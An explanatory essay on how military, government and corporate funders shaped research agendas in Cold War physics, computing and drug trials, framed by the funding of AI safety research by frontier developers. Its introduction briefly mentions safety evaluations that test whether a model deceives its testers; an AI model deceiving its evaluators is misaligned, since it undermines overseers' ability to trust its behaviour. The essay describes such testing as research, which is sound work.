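# How funders shaped research in physics, computing and semiconductors, and what that suggests for AI safety research

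## How can a funder change what researchers study, and how would anyone know?

Most scientific research costs more than the researchers can pay, so it depends on a funder, or patron, which may be a military service, a civilian agency, a company, a foundation or a rich individual. A research agenda is the set of questions that a field or laboratory works on and the share of effort each one gets. Historians and economists have long argued about how far funders set the agenda, especially in strategic technologies, meaning those that states treat as decisive for military or economic power. The usual cases are nuclear physics, computing and semiconductors, and more recently artificial intelligence (AI).

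In AI, the companies that train the most capable models also pay for research into the dangers of those models. These companies, which include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are called frontier developers. AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accidents or goals that nobody intended. One branch, alignment, tries to make models act as their developers or users intend. Interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, not just its answers. Safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, or behaves dangerously, for instance by deceiving its testers. Other researchers design safeguards that limit the damage when a user has bad intentions or a model misbehaves. Some of this work is pre-deployment research, done on a model in the laboratory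 before release, and some is post-deployment research, which studies the model's effects once people use it.

### Who pays, and what they want

A military service is a mission agency, a government body that funds research to serve its own task. It wants weapons, defences and communications, preferably before its rivals have them. A civilian body such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF) has the broader aim of increasing knowledge. *Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li, 2022) sets out the usual economic case for such funding, which is that one firm's discovery also helps its competitors, so firms left to themselves spend too little on basic research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) falls between the two, because its mission is better health but it places few restrictions on what most applicants may propose. Foundations and individual donors pursue whatever purpose the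 founder or donor chose, such as finding a cure for a disease whose sufferers cannot pay for one.

Companies want products, but *Open Science as an Economic Institution*, a set of 2022 lecture slides by Azoulay, lists other possible motives for corporate basic research, including prestige, recruiting, and having staff who can understand other people's discoveries. The slides also describe a model by the economists Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein in which universities and companies differ in who picks the project. University scientists pick their own. A company's owner can keep that right or give it to the scientists, who will then work for lower pay. Giving it up makes most sense early on, when a product is many steps away. Near the end, one wrong step loses the whole payoff, so the owner does better to keep control. If the model is right, the same company could let scientists choose their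 projects in a laboratory doing early research and choose the projects itself in a laboratory close to a product.

The form of payment also affects how much a funder steers research. A research contract specifies what the researcher must deliver. A prize pays whoever reaches a stated target. A grant pays in advance for results that nobody can specify yet, so the funder may steer the research very little. Azoulay and Li give the example of Ronald Rivest, a young computer scientist who received an NSF grant titled "concrete computational complexity". He and two colleagues used it to develop the RSA algorithm, which made secure commerce on the internet possible, though the NSF had not asked for that or foreseen it.

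### Five routes of influence

The simplest way for a funder to steer research is to reserve money for chosen topics. The NIH does this through calls known as "requests for applications". *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) describes how Congress asked for research on Zika after the 2016–17 outbreak, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in one of these calls. The call also covered many other viruses and drug-resistant bacteria, so NIH staff had diluted Congress's request.

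A funder can also influence research by choosing whom to fund instead of which topics to fund. Drug companies funded the cardiologist Robert Winkle's work on medicines that suppress irregular heartbeats. After he identified a potentially deadly side effect, he began to test the drugs more rigorously. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, by the philosophers Holman and Bruner (2017), reports that the companies then cancelled his contracts.

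A funder that supplies or withholds equipment can influence the research of everyone who needs it. In the 1980s Harvard researchers engineered the OncoMouse, a mouse genetically predisposed to cancer, and the chemical company DuPont licensed it out on terms that included claims on later inventions and review of articles. In 1999 the NIH persuaded DuPont to accept a simple licence. Azoulay describes a 2016 study by Murray and colleagues that tracked citations to the original articles on the mice covered by such NIH agreements. After the agreements, citations from papers on subjects new to that line of work rose by about a quarter, while those from papers on the old subjects showed no clear change. DuPont held this power as Harvard's licensee, not as a funder of the researchers who used the mouse, but a funder that provides a reactor or computing time has the same power and can use it to widen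 a field or narrow it.

A funder can also influence what researchers study by choosing how to measure success. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to any team that could improve its recommendation algorithm, and it measured improvement solely by the average error in predicting users' ratings. More than 2,000 teams entered, according to Azoulay and Li. A team could not win by improving recommendations in ways that this measure didn't capture.

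Finally, a funder may control publication. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) write in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that scientists at technology companies generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company hid research on risks to children using its virtual-reality products. Meta has answered that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Governments have a stronger form of this control because they can classify research results, which legally restricts who may see them.

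These routes leave very different amounts of evidence. A call for applications is a public document, but when a company lets a contract lapse, the only sign in the record may be that a researcher published less.

### The counterfactual problem

Even if the military paid for most of a field, its accounts alone can't show whether it shaped the research. Suppose 20 of a field's 100 researchers work on topic X, and five years after a new funder arrives, it is paying 40 people to work on X. The funder's accounts would look the same in three different cases. The money may have drawn 20 researchers away from other topics, leaving 60 there instead of 80. It may have brought in 20 newcomers, so that the field grew to 120 and the other topics lost nobody. Or X may have become exciting for scientific reasons, and the same 20 people would have moved to it whoever paid.

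These cases differ in what researchers would have studied if the money had come from elsewhere or not at all. Headcounts help a little to tell them apart. If work on other topics fell as X grew, growth of the field alone can't explain the change. If it did not fall, the field may only have grown, although the agenda has still changed in the sense that X's share of the effort rose from a fifth to a third. But headcounts can't show whether people would have moved to X anyway.

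Knowing whether a funder changed what researchers study requires a comparison. A historian can look for what researchers proposed before the money came, and which proposals the funder turned down. An economist can compare scientists who won grants with similar ones who just missed, or follow a field through a sudden change in the rules, as with the OncoMouse. The cleanest comparison is a randomised one, which funders have hardly ever made. Myers, in *Experimentation at NIH* (2023), wrote that no NIH policy had ever rested on experimental evidence. The agency's New Innovator Award had clearly paid for impressive projects, but without an experiment it was extremely difficult to say whether they would have been funded anyway. Researchers have randomised hypothetical grants instead. Myers and Tham, in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), offered a representative sample of US academics imaginary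 grants of varying size and length and asked how each would change their plans. Longer grants made them more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Such survey answers are weaker evidence than observed behaviour.

Estimates of a funder's influence also depend on whether one examines research plans or results. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares strategic health programmes of the European Union and the NIH, using the descriptions of funded projects and the papers that resulted. The programmes clearly reshaped the descriptions but had a more moderate effect on the papers. A study of the descriptions alone would therefore have overstated the funders' influence. The difference may arise because applicants learn to describe their work in the funder's vocabulary, and perhaps also because laboratories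 cannot change what they are good at within the life of a grant.

All of these methods work poorly when one patron dominates a field, because no researchers are left outside its influence to serve as a comparison group. The effect of military funding on American physics is disputed largely because there is no such group.

### A biased field of honest researchers

Holman and Bruner argue that a funder can bias a field without changing any scientist's conclusions, although discussions of industry money usually focus on that kind of corruption. The process, which they call industrial selection, requires a community whose members already use different methods, a career system that rewards productivity, and a funder who can choose which of them to fund.

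Their historical case is the dispute in which Winkle lost his contracts. In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs against irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which took years and a lot of money. Joel Morganroth, and at first Winkle, counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks, on the theory that fewer of them would mean fewer heart attacks. Companies funded the researchers who used the quick measure. Those researchers published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their measure became the default even among scientists without industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly raised patients' risk of death. Morganroth had used the same method before and after the companies started paying him, and many industry-funded researchers helped to lead the trial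 that exposed the danger, which is decent evidence that the companies had not bought anyone's opinion.

A sceptic could still suspect unconscious influence, so Holman and Bruner built a simulation that excludes it. Twenty simulated researchers choose between treatment A, which succeeds 50% of the time, and treatment B, which succeeds 45% of the time. In each round, every researcher runs trials of the treatment she currently believes is better, then uses Bayes's rule (the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence) to update her beliefs on her own data and her neighbours'. Because researchers' methods differ, the simulation draws each one's success rates from a bell curve around the true values, so B looks better in some researchers' trials than in others'. Occasionally a researcher leaves and a newcomer adopts the methods of an existing member, chosen with probability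 proportional to that member's output.

The company sells B, and its only intervention is to pay for extra trials by researchers whose methods favour B by more than a set margin (three percentage points in the main runs). These trials give the researchers' neighbours more data favouring B and attract more newcomers to the methods that favour it. Even modest funding made the community significantly less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more funding made it less likely still. When all researchers used identical methods, the company could not select among them, and the effect disappeared.

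A much simpler calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows how fast this can happen. Take two groups of 50 researchers. Methods in the first group give results the funder likes 60% of the time, and methods in the second do so 40% of the time. Everyone does one study per round, and each favourable result adds one researcher to the group that produced it. In expectation, the groups number 80 and 70 after one round, so the first group's share has risen from 50% to 53%. Each further round multiplies the ratio between them by 1.6/1.4. After ten rounds the ratio is about 3.8 to 1, and the first group has about 79% of the field. The second group has also grown, from 50 people to more than 1,400, so its members could truthfully report that the funder had been generous to them.

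Public money does not automatically correct the bias that company money introduces. Holman and Bruner added a public agency to their model that supports any researcher above a threshold of productivity. This made the bias worse, because company money had helped the researchers whom companies favoured over the threshold. The agency reduced the bias only when it ignored industry-funded trials in judging productivity.

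Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the simulated company knows from the start how each researcher's method will perform, which no real company could. They also doubt that a real agency could tell which work to ignore, because funding disclosures are so unreliable. In their own version, the company starts without this knowledge and learns from results as they come in. It still shifts the consensus, and does so more easily when the community is more diverse. Adding a second funder that allocates money at random seems to counteract the bias effectively. The mechanism therefore doesn't require foreknowledge, but both papers show only that it can work. Industry-sponsored drug trials do favour their sponsors more often than independent trials do, and selection is one possible explanation, along with study designs that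 suit the sponsor and unpublished failures.

### The price of a change of topic

Persuading scientists to work on something new is expensive, and a funder can avoid it by selecting scientists who already do the work it wants. The best estimate of the cost comes from Myers's *The Elasticity of Science*, which uses the NIH's requests for applications. Myers paired roughly 140,000 scientists with requests they might have answered, about 20 million pairs in all. For each pair, he measured how closely the request resembled the scientist's earlier publications, using an algorithm that gives most weight to rare terms they share. Only about one pair in 1,800 led to an application.

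If scientists could change topic without difficulty, they would apply to the calls with the most money per applicant until that advantage disappeared. How often they pass up well-funded calls far from their own work therefore indicates how hard they find it to switch. Myers estimated how much the chance of applying rises with more money and with a closer match to a scientist's work, allowing for the number of rivals each scientist could expect. Comparing the two effects showed that moving a scientist by one standard deviation of similarity took about a fourfold increase in expected funding. An earlier version of the paper put this at an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

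One standard deviation is a short distance. Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Its likely next projects range from a dengue vaccine in the same species, through a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, to a method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses. The fourfold increase would move the team one step along that range. Changing direction is hard partly because single instruments often cost more than $100,000, and partly because researchers have specialised knowledge and preferences. In the raw data, being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

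The price of distance alone may be somewhat lower than this figure. NIH staff told Myers that they use these calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, which suggests that scientists were already avoiding those topics for other reasons. Myers also found that the calls drew scientists who were more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost of targeted funding.

The estimate is evidence against the idea that established researchers simply study whatever is funded. But it covers people who already have a body of work to leave behind. Doctoral students have hardly any, and tend to learn the methods of whichever laboratory has a place for them, much like the newcomers in Holman and Bruner's simulation. If that is right, a funder can change a field more cheaply by influencing what new researchers learn than by persuading professors to switch, though the change may take a generation to appear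 in the record.

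## Did military money change what physicists studied?

According to the historian Paul Forman (1987), defence-related agencies supplied 96% of the money for academic physics research in the United States in 1949 and 98% in 1954. These agencies included the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency that made nuclear weapons and also paid for particle accelerators with no direct military use. Historians sometimes call all of this money "military" anyway, as Kaiser (2020) does in the lecture slides *Cold War Classroom*. The figures show how heavily academic physicists relied on defence-related agencies, but not how much of their work the armed services wanted.

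Physicists knew about the connection at the time. In *Physics, physicists, and security* (1956), Phelps and Pollard wrote that for fifteen years a high proportion of American physicists' working hours had been related to national security "in one way or another".

### Forman's argument

Agencies such as the Office of Naval Research (ONR) funded much basic research and left universities considerable freedom, so a physicist could reasonably say that military money had not pulled the field into weapons work. In *Behind Quantum Electronics*, Forman argued that the money had turned basic research itself towards techniques and devices that the services could use, even in laboratories whose work was unclassified. According to da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov's *Convergence in Cold War Physics* (2019), Forman held that wartime equipment and habits, together with the scale of military funding, helped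 determine which research physicists considered important and achievable.

Forman was also harsh about the physicists themselves. He said they enjoyed only "the illusion of autonomy", as quoted in *The politics of big science in the Cold War* (Wang, 1995). He went further in a line quoted on one of Kaiser's slides, saying that they "pretended a fundamental character to their work that it scarcely had". He could be right that the research agenda moved but wrong that physicists were deceiving themselves, and there is much better evidence for the first claim than for the second.

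### From radar to the maser and the atomic clock

Forman's main example is the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser. A molecule can hold only certain amounts of energy. When radiation of the right frequency passes a molecule in a higher energy state, the molecule can drop to a lower state and add its energy to the radiation. Einstein described this process, called stimulated emission, in 1917. If enough molecules in a metal cavity are in the higher state, radiation from some triggers emission from others, and the cavity produces a very pure microwave signal.

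Before the war, physicists had many of the ideas and methods needed to build a maser, but nobody built one. Many of them then learned to handle microwaves by working on radar during the war, and afterwards they could take surplus equipment back to their universities. They used it to measure which microwave frequencies molecules absorb, a technique called microwave spectroscopy. One of them was Charles Townes, who worked at Columbia University's Radiation Laboratory with Army and Navy support. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Bright Idea*, the Office of Naval Research (ONR) pressed him and other physicists to find a way of making powerful beams at ever shorter wavelengths.

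Townes sketched his solution on a park bench in Washington in the spring of 1951. His student James Gordon and a postdoctoral researcher, Herbert Zeiger, tried to build it. In 1953 they changed the plan so that the apparatus would also work as a spectrometer, which would give Gordon a thesis even if the maser failed. Two senior physicists at Columbia, Isidor Rabi and Polykarp Kusch, pressed Townes to give up. The maser first worked in April 1954. The Navy had set the problem, but Gordon's need for a thesis influenced the design, and the pressure to stop came from other physicists.

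Atomic clocks, which keep time by the frequency of radiation that an atom absorbs, have a similar history. Forman (1985), in *Atomichron*, traces the idea back to the physicists Maxwell and Kelvin in the 1870s. By 1940 Rabi had picked caesium as the best atom, but electronics at the time couldn't control such high frequencies. Radar solved that problem within six years. In 1948 the US National Bureau of Standards had a working clock based on ammonia, and by 1951 transfers from the Department of Defense made up 80% of the Bureau's budget.

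In 1953, Jerrold Zacharias began work on two caesium clocks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His laboratory had inherited the staff and equipment of the wartime radar project and was funded by a contract with the armed services. One clock was a two-storey tower in which atoms would fly upwards, slow down and fall back, allowing about a second to observe each one. It was expected to be several hundred times more precise than the Bureau's caesium machine, and Zacharias remembered Rabi's old idea of putting clocks on mountains to show the effect of gravity on time. The other was a small clock on a trolley, designed to convince industrial engineers that they could sell one. The small clock worked in August 1954 and led to a commercial product, the Atomichron, two years later. Zacharias abandoned the tower in 1957 because the slow atoms it needed never appeared.

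The tower failed for reasons of physics, after absorbing a large part of the laboratory's resources for four years on the same military contract as the saleable device. This counts against a crude version of Forman's thesis, in which the saleable device won because the funder wanted devices. In Britain, the director of the National Physical Laboratory wanted a caesium clock in 1950, but defence work was one of the things that delayed the project until 1953. The British apparatus ran in 1955 and later provided the frequency that defines the second.

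The Soviet Union is the nearest thing to a comparison group, and physicists there also developed a maser. Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov had the idea without knowing of Townes's work, as da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov show from archival reports. Prokhorov had chosen microwave spectroscopy because it was advancing quickly in America, his equipment came from surplus radar sets, and about a third of his laboratory's research was classified. Because both countries' militaries supported much the same research, the comparison can't show what physicists would have done without military support.

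Comparing Soviet and American work on the maser can show what the funders did not decide. Basov and Prokhorov belonged to a Russian school that specialised in the mathematics of oscillations, and they had a good theory of the device before they had a working maser. The Americans built theirs by trial and error. They calculated that its signal should spread over about 4 kilohertz, but the observed spread was 6 to 8 kilohertz. Basov included an effect that the Americans had left out and calculated a spread of 7 kilohertz.

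### Kevles's reply

In *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990), the historian Daniel Kevles replied that Forman had portrayed physicists as too passive. They sat on the committees that told the services which technologies to develop, and they helped set the policy that funded them. Zacharias, for example, was a leading member of several strategic studies for the military in the decade after the war. If physicists helped decide what the services wanted, a match between their research and military needs doesn't prove that the services imposed that research.

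Kevles also objected that calling physics "distorted" requires an undistorted version to compare it with. Physics has always depended on funders and their interests, and there is no record of how it would have developed without them. Even in the 1930s, Ernest Lawrence raised money for his cyclotrons at Berkeley partly by promising medical uses, so that decade isn't a neutral baseline. In Wang's summary, Kevles thought the new military connection diversified physics and that most physicists welcomed this, especially after the Korean War began. Physicists gained new subjects and instruments, and many thought defending the country was a good use of their time.

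This is a strong objection to the word "distortion" but a weaker one to the claim that military money changed the agenda, because one can show that the agenda changed without knowing what it should have been. That physicists welcomed the money is also weak evidence against the claim. Holman and Bruner showed in a simulation that a funder can change a field of honest researchers just by choosing whom to support. The physicists who advised the Pentagon may have had real influence there partly because they already shared its concerns.

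### Who was using whom at Stanford?

Wang tests the two positions on the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC), a two-mile machine for firing electrons at targets. When Stanford's physicists asked the government for it in 1957, they justified it almost entirely by its value to particle physics. The Pentagon's leaders were wary of running such a large project with no apparent military use, although ONR wanted it. The physicist Eugene Wigner complained that SLAC would harm national defence by drawing young scientists away from military research.

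Among themselves, physicists argued about SLAC in scientific terms. Rabi and Hans Bethe thought the proposed energy was too high, and Stanford replied with a list of problems in particle physics that might require it. Cold War arguments appeared when government officials discussed the project. In March 1960, when President Eisenhower's budget director wanted to leave the accelerator out of the next budget, the president's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, said that "national prestige" was at stake, and the officials present agreed to keep studying it. A year later, President Kennedy noticed that an AEC chart listed an American machine of 12.5 billion electronvolts against a Soviet one of 50 billion. Congress approved SLAC in 1961 at an estimated cost of $114 million, to be funded by the AEC. Its experiments later provided strong evidence for quarks.

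Wang concludes, from what he calls limited evidence, that the case supports Kevles's picture of mutual dependence. Scientists chose the machine and used the Cold War to get it. But the case was likely to favour Kevles, because it comes from the years just after the Soviet satellite Sputnik, when scientists had unusual influence in the White House. Kennedy's budget director warned that money committed to high-energy physics could not go to other sciences. The Cold War helped particle physicists get a larger share of the money, even if it may not have determined what they studied.

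### Lasers and missile defence

The military knew much more clearly what it wanted from the laser. *The Birth of the Laser* (Bromberg 1988) describes how an officer from the Air Force's research office approached Townes and his colleagues early in 1957 to suggest masers at shorter wavelengths. By that autumn Townes was working out how to make one for visible light, and the Air Force soon paid for his attempt. The Pentagon's new Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) was interested in beam weapons, and when a small company called TRG asked for $300,000 to develop a laser, ARPA gave it $999,000.

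All five kinds of laser that existed by the end of 1960 came from company laboratories rather than from either project. Theodore Maiman built the first at Hughes Research Laboratories with company money, although his supervisor doubted that his material, ruby, would work. Bromberg attributes such freedom partly to a shortage of scientists, which forced companies to let them choose their own problems. But Hughes also depended on defence contracts, and a company may give its staff more freedom to explore when it expects a large customer to buy the results. In this case, the prospect of military sales probably mattered more than military research grants.

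Once lasers existed, the armed services tried to turn them into weapons. Seidel (1988), in *How the Military Responded to the Laser*, quotes an Army general who in 1962 thought the laser might be the biggest breakthrough in weapons "since the atomic bomb". Seidel argues that competition between the services moved effort too early from exploring lasers to building bigger ones. By 1980 the services had spent $1.5 billion on high-energy lasers without getting a practical weapon for destroying missiles, while more modest devices for measuring distances and guiding bombs succeeded. Because it feared a shortage of trained people, the Army also gave more than $2.7 million to 23 universities to "stimulate defense oriented research in modern optics", an unusually plain statement of a funder's intention to change academic research.

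Missile defence influenced more abstract work too. Glass and air respond in proportion to light of ordinary brightness, but not to an intense laser beam, which can change colour, scatter, or focus itself until it damages the glass. Nonlinear optics is the study of these effects, and anyone who wants to send a destructive beam through the atmosphere needs to understand them. At the end of 1961, a group of experts including Townes, Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Norman Kroll of Columbia recommended that ARPA start a high-priority project on powerful lasers. In his article *The Consultants* (2015), Benjamin Wilson follows physicists like these between secret advisory work and open publication, and argues that problems from missile defence helped form nonlinear optics as an academic subject.

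Peter Franken's group at the University of Michigan had used a ruby laser to double the frequency of light earlier in 1961, so missile defence did not create nonlinear optics. But it gave leading physicists a reason to work on particular effects. Forman and Kevles can both be right about this, because the content of the physics reflected a military problem, and physicists had helped persuade the military to fund work on it.

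### What students learned

Kaiser objects to Forman's analysis on different grounds. He calls it "dollar determinism" because it doesn't explain how money could influence ideas. He argues that it did so through class sizes. The government wanted more physicists, and after Sputnik, advocates of training more of them repeated a claim that the Soviet Union was producing two to three times as many scientists and engineers. That figure counted graduates in agriculture and health. Excluding them and including graduates in science and mathematics reduced the Soviet lead by a factor of ten. Congress still passed a $1 billion education act in 1958, and graduate physics classes, which had been growing since the war, kept growing.

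Quantum theory predicts the results of experiments extremely well, but physicists have never agreed on what it says about the world, for instance on what role an observer plays in a measurement. In the 1930s the oral examinations at the California Institute of Technology covered such questions. By the 1950s students there were advising each other to memorise standard problems. Kaiser compared graduate courses in quantum theory from the mid-1950s:

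| | Average enrolment | Share of course on interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Philosophical" courses | 12.7 | 12.8% |
| "Pragmatic" courses | 39.3 | 2.6% |

A professor can discuss essays on the nature of measurement with thirteen students, but with forty it is much easier to assign calculations. Research suffered similarly. In the mid-1950s a committee at Berkeley judged that a physicist who worked on the foundations of quantum field theory would not be very valuable to the department, because his subject was hard to divide into doctoral theses.

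Kaiser considered other explanations. Nobody had solved the puzzles, and physicists outside the United States still worked on them. A department's style of teaching did not correlate with where its students found jobs, so defence employers don't seem to have dictated how physics was taught. Britain and Canada had a similar boom in students and similar textbooks. In Western Europe, where enrolments grew little after the war, textbooks kept their long philosophical sections.

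The American boom then ended. In 1963 the American Institute of Physics' job service had 514 jobs for 449 students, and in 1971 it had 53 jobs for 1,053. Stanford's general examination had used true-or-false questions when classes were large, but essays came to make up 40% of it, and in 1972 the department started an informal seminar on "speculations in physics". Students' tastes were also changing around 1970, which may explain part of the reversal. Still, Kaiser's comparisons between classrooms, countries and decades all point the same way, which is stronger evidence than most arguments about patronage have. The military had not asked physicists to stop discussing the meaning of quantum theory, and a civilian patron that filled the lecture halls as quickly would probably have had the same effect.

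Stuart Leslie's *The Cold War and American Science* (1993) describes a more direct influence on teaching at MIT and Stanford. Military contracts built up laboratories in electronics and aeronautics, professors based courses and textbooks on the problems they met there, and students took what they learned to defence companies. Laboratory posts could also lead to senior positions. Of the first three directors of Zacharias's laboratory at MIT, two became presidents of the university and the other later directed Lincoln Laboratory, which worked on air defence. A student could therefore learn what counted as good work without meeting anybody from the Pentagon. Leslie admitted that nobody could say how the two universities would have developed under other priorities.

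### What the Navy did not ask about the ocean

The questions a funder neglected are easier to see when they concern the same subject as the ones it paid for. Naomi Oreskes uses oceanography as such a case in *Science on a Mission* (2021). The US Navy needed to hide its submarines and find Soviet ones, so it paid oceanographers to study how sound travels through water, how currents move and what shape the sea floor has. It was much less interested in the ocean as a place where animals live.

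Oceanographers learned a great deal with Navy money. In 1977 they used *Alvin*, a submersible the Navy had paid for, to discover hot springs on the Pacific floor, along with animals that live without sunlight. But they did little research on how underwater noise affects whales. In the 1990s a group led by Walter Munk, who had worked with the Navy for decades, proposed to measure the warming of the Pacific by timing loud sounds across it. Opponents asked whether the sounds would harm marine mammals, and after half a century of research on sound in the sea, scientists had little evidence on the question.

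Other agencies paid for marine biology, so the Navy did not stop anyone from studying it. Without Navy money, American oceanography would have been much smaller, and oceanographers might have known no more about whales and far less about currents. Still, the omission is specific and people could recognise it at the time, which makes it better evidence than a general suspicion that physics might have developed differently.

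### Which claims survive the counterfactual test?

Forman's claim that military demand and radar equipment led to masers and atomic clocks sooner holds up well. The basic ideas existed before the war, but working devices were built only after it, in more than one country. Nobody knows how many years the military saved.

The evidence that work on devices displaced work on fundamental questions is weaker. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006), a later article by Bromberg, points out that the same physicists often did both. Her example is Marlan Scully, who worked on military devices and the foundations of quantum theory at the same time and used each to help the other. But one physicist's career can't show how a whole field divided its effort. That would require counting papers by topic in countries with different funders.

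Kaiser's claim about teaching holds up best, but only as a claim about the effects of rapid growth, whoever pays for it. Kevles is right that no comparison could show that physics would have been truer or better without the Cold War.

### The Super Collider

If the Cold War was the reason for much of this spending, its end should have changed what physicists could get funded. The Superconducting Super Collider, an 87-kilometre ring under construction in Texas, would have collided protons at far higher energies than any earlier machine. President Reagan approved it in 1987, and the Soviet Union dissolved four years later. Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion on it and its expected total cost had more than doubled, to about $11 billion.

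Wang links the 1993 decision to cancel the collider to a shift in national concerns from intellectual achievement to economic competitiveness. Particle physicists had long defended their field with a remark by Robert Wilson, the first director of the Fermilab accelerator laboratory, that it did nothing for the country's defence "except to help make it worth defending". That argument was no longer enough. But the project also faced rising costs, doubts about its management, a Congress anxious to cut the deficit and a lack of foreign partners, and these problems might have ended it in any decade.

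Like the collider, the space station was over budget and had begun as a Cold War project. In June 1993 it survived in the House of Representatives by one vote, and the next day the House voted by 280 to 150 to end the collider. Later that year the Clinton administration brought Russia into the station as a partner, which gave it a new purpose in foreign policy, and in 1994 the House supported it by a wide margin. Nobody found a new strategic purpose for the collider. The station's contracts also benefited many more congressional districts, so these two cases can't separate the effect of strategy from that of ordinary politics, but they fit the view that very expensive science needs a reason that non-scientists accept.

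Physicists kept studying how particles acquire mass, the main question the collider was meant to answer, because European governments were willing to pay for the work. CERN, their civilian research laboratory near Geneva, built a less powerful machine, and physicists there, many of them American, found the Higgs boson in 2012.

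## Did military funders direct computing research or leave it free?

Governments funded electronic computing almost from the start, so historians have even less of a before-and-after comparison than they do for physics, which was already an old science when the armed services began to pay for most of it. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the federal government paid for roughly three-quarters of the American computer field in the 1950s. Its contracts covered more than half of IBM's research and development in that decade, and about 35% in 1963.

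Universities depended on the government for longer than companies did. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), the federal government provided about two-thirds of all American spending on computer research in the 1950s but only 15% by 1979, partly because the computer industry had grown so much. But federal agencies provided about 70% of the money for university computer science research from 1973 into the 1990s, according to the National Research Council. That figure doesn't measure military influence, because it includes money from civilian agencies such as the NSF, which by 1977 was the largest federal funder of basic research in the subject.

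### From flight simulator to air defence

In 1944 the US Navy wanted a flight simulator that could imitate any aircraft. Until then, each new design had needed its own. The simulator had to work in real time, responding as fast as the pilot moved the controls. Jay Forrester, who led the work on its computer at MIT, soon decided that an analogue machine, which represents numbers by physical quantities such as voltages, would be too slow. Early in 1946 he chose a digital design. He also widened the goal from a simulator to a general-purpose computer, Whirlwind, that could do many other jobs in real time.

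The Navy was now paying for something it had not ordered. Forrester had first planned to spend two years and $875,000. By 1947 he expected the computer alone to cost almost $3 million, and by 1949 Whirlwind was taking nearly 65% of the Office of Naval Research's budget for mathematics. The office planned to cut the project's funding from $1.15 million a year to $250,000 in 1951, and the cut might well have ended the project.

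By then the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, and the Air Force was worried about bombers. George Valley, an MIT physicist who chaired a committee on air defence, realised that Whirlwind might be able to process radar reports as they arrived, and persuaded the Air Force to support it. In all, the Navy spent about $3.6 million on the machine, and the Air Force $13.8 million.

Whirlwind's weak point was its memory. Several other laboratories were developing mercury delay lines, which stored data as pulses of sound, but Forrester had rejected them as too slow. He chose tubes that stored each bit as an electric charge, but they were expensive and unreliable. He then tried magnetic cores, small rings that each hold one bit by the direction of their magnetism. The computer can reach any ring directly, without waiting for a pulse to come round. By 1953 cores had replaced all of Whirlwind's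 tubes. By 1958 they had displaced every other kind of computer memory, and they remained dominant until 1973.

IBM built production versions of Whirlwind for the Air Force's new air defence system, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE). At each of its 23 centres, computers combined radar reports and displayed aircraft on screens for operators to track and identify. SAGE cost $8 billion to $12 billion and was out of date by the time the last centre opened in 1963, because the main threat had shifted from bombers to missiles. But IBM earned more than $500 million from it and used the technology in developing an airline reservation system. The Air Force also began nearly two dozen command-and-control systems in the late 1950s, most of which descended from SAGE in some way, according to *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar, 2018).

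Military need therefore gave engineers a demanding problem but not its solution. Forrester and Everett (1990), in *The Whirlwind computer project*, recalled "several shifts in objectives" but wrote that real-time control had been the aim from the start, so it came from the Navy's simulator rather than from air defence. Neither the Navy nor the Air Force asked for magnetic cores, but the Air Force was willing to pay for faster memory because a radar operator, unlike a scientist calculating the path of a shell, could not put up with slow memory. Even inside SAGE, engineers had some freedom. Norman Taylor, one of the designers, remembered building a 65,000-word memory with a "pocket of money" for advanced research, without asking the steering committee.

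A civilian funder might also have wanted real-time computers, perhaps to run telephone exchanges. AT&T, which did most American civilian telecommunications research, introduced its first computer-controlled exchange in 1963, after SAGE was complete. This suggests that the Air Force brought real-time computing forward by some years, although the comparison is loose because a telephone company has a lot of old equipment to protect, which may make it slower to adopt computers.

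### Licklider's broad grants

In 1962 ARPA, the Pentagon agency that had paid for TRG's laser, set up an Information Processing Techniques Office under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. The official justification was President Kennedy's call for better military command and control systems. Licklider had a broader goal. His 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis" was about people and computers thinking together. "I wanted interactive computing, I wanted time-sharing," he said later, in an interview quoted by the National Research Council. Time-sharing lets many people use one large computer at once by switching between them so quickly that each seems to have it to himself.

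Licklider's largest early project, Project MAC at MIT, received $25 million between 1963 and 1970. About a third of its annual budget went to artificial intelligence, with few specific objectives. The office mostly used contracts, but it handled them more like grants. A programme manager with an idea had to convince only the heads of the office and of ARPA, with no outside peer review. Contracts ran for several years, so doctoral students could count on funding until they finished their theses. Most managers were researchers on leave from universities, and they usually let the people they funded publish.

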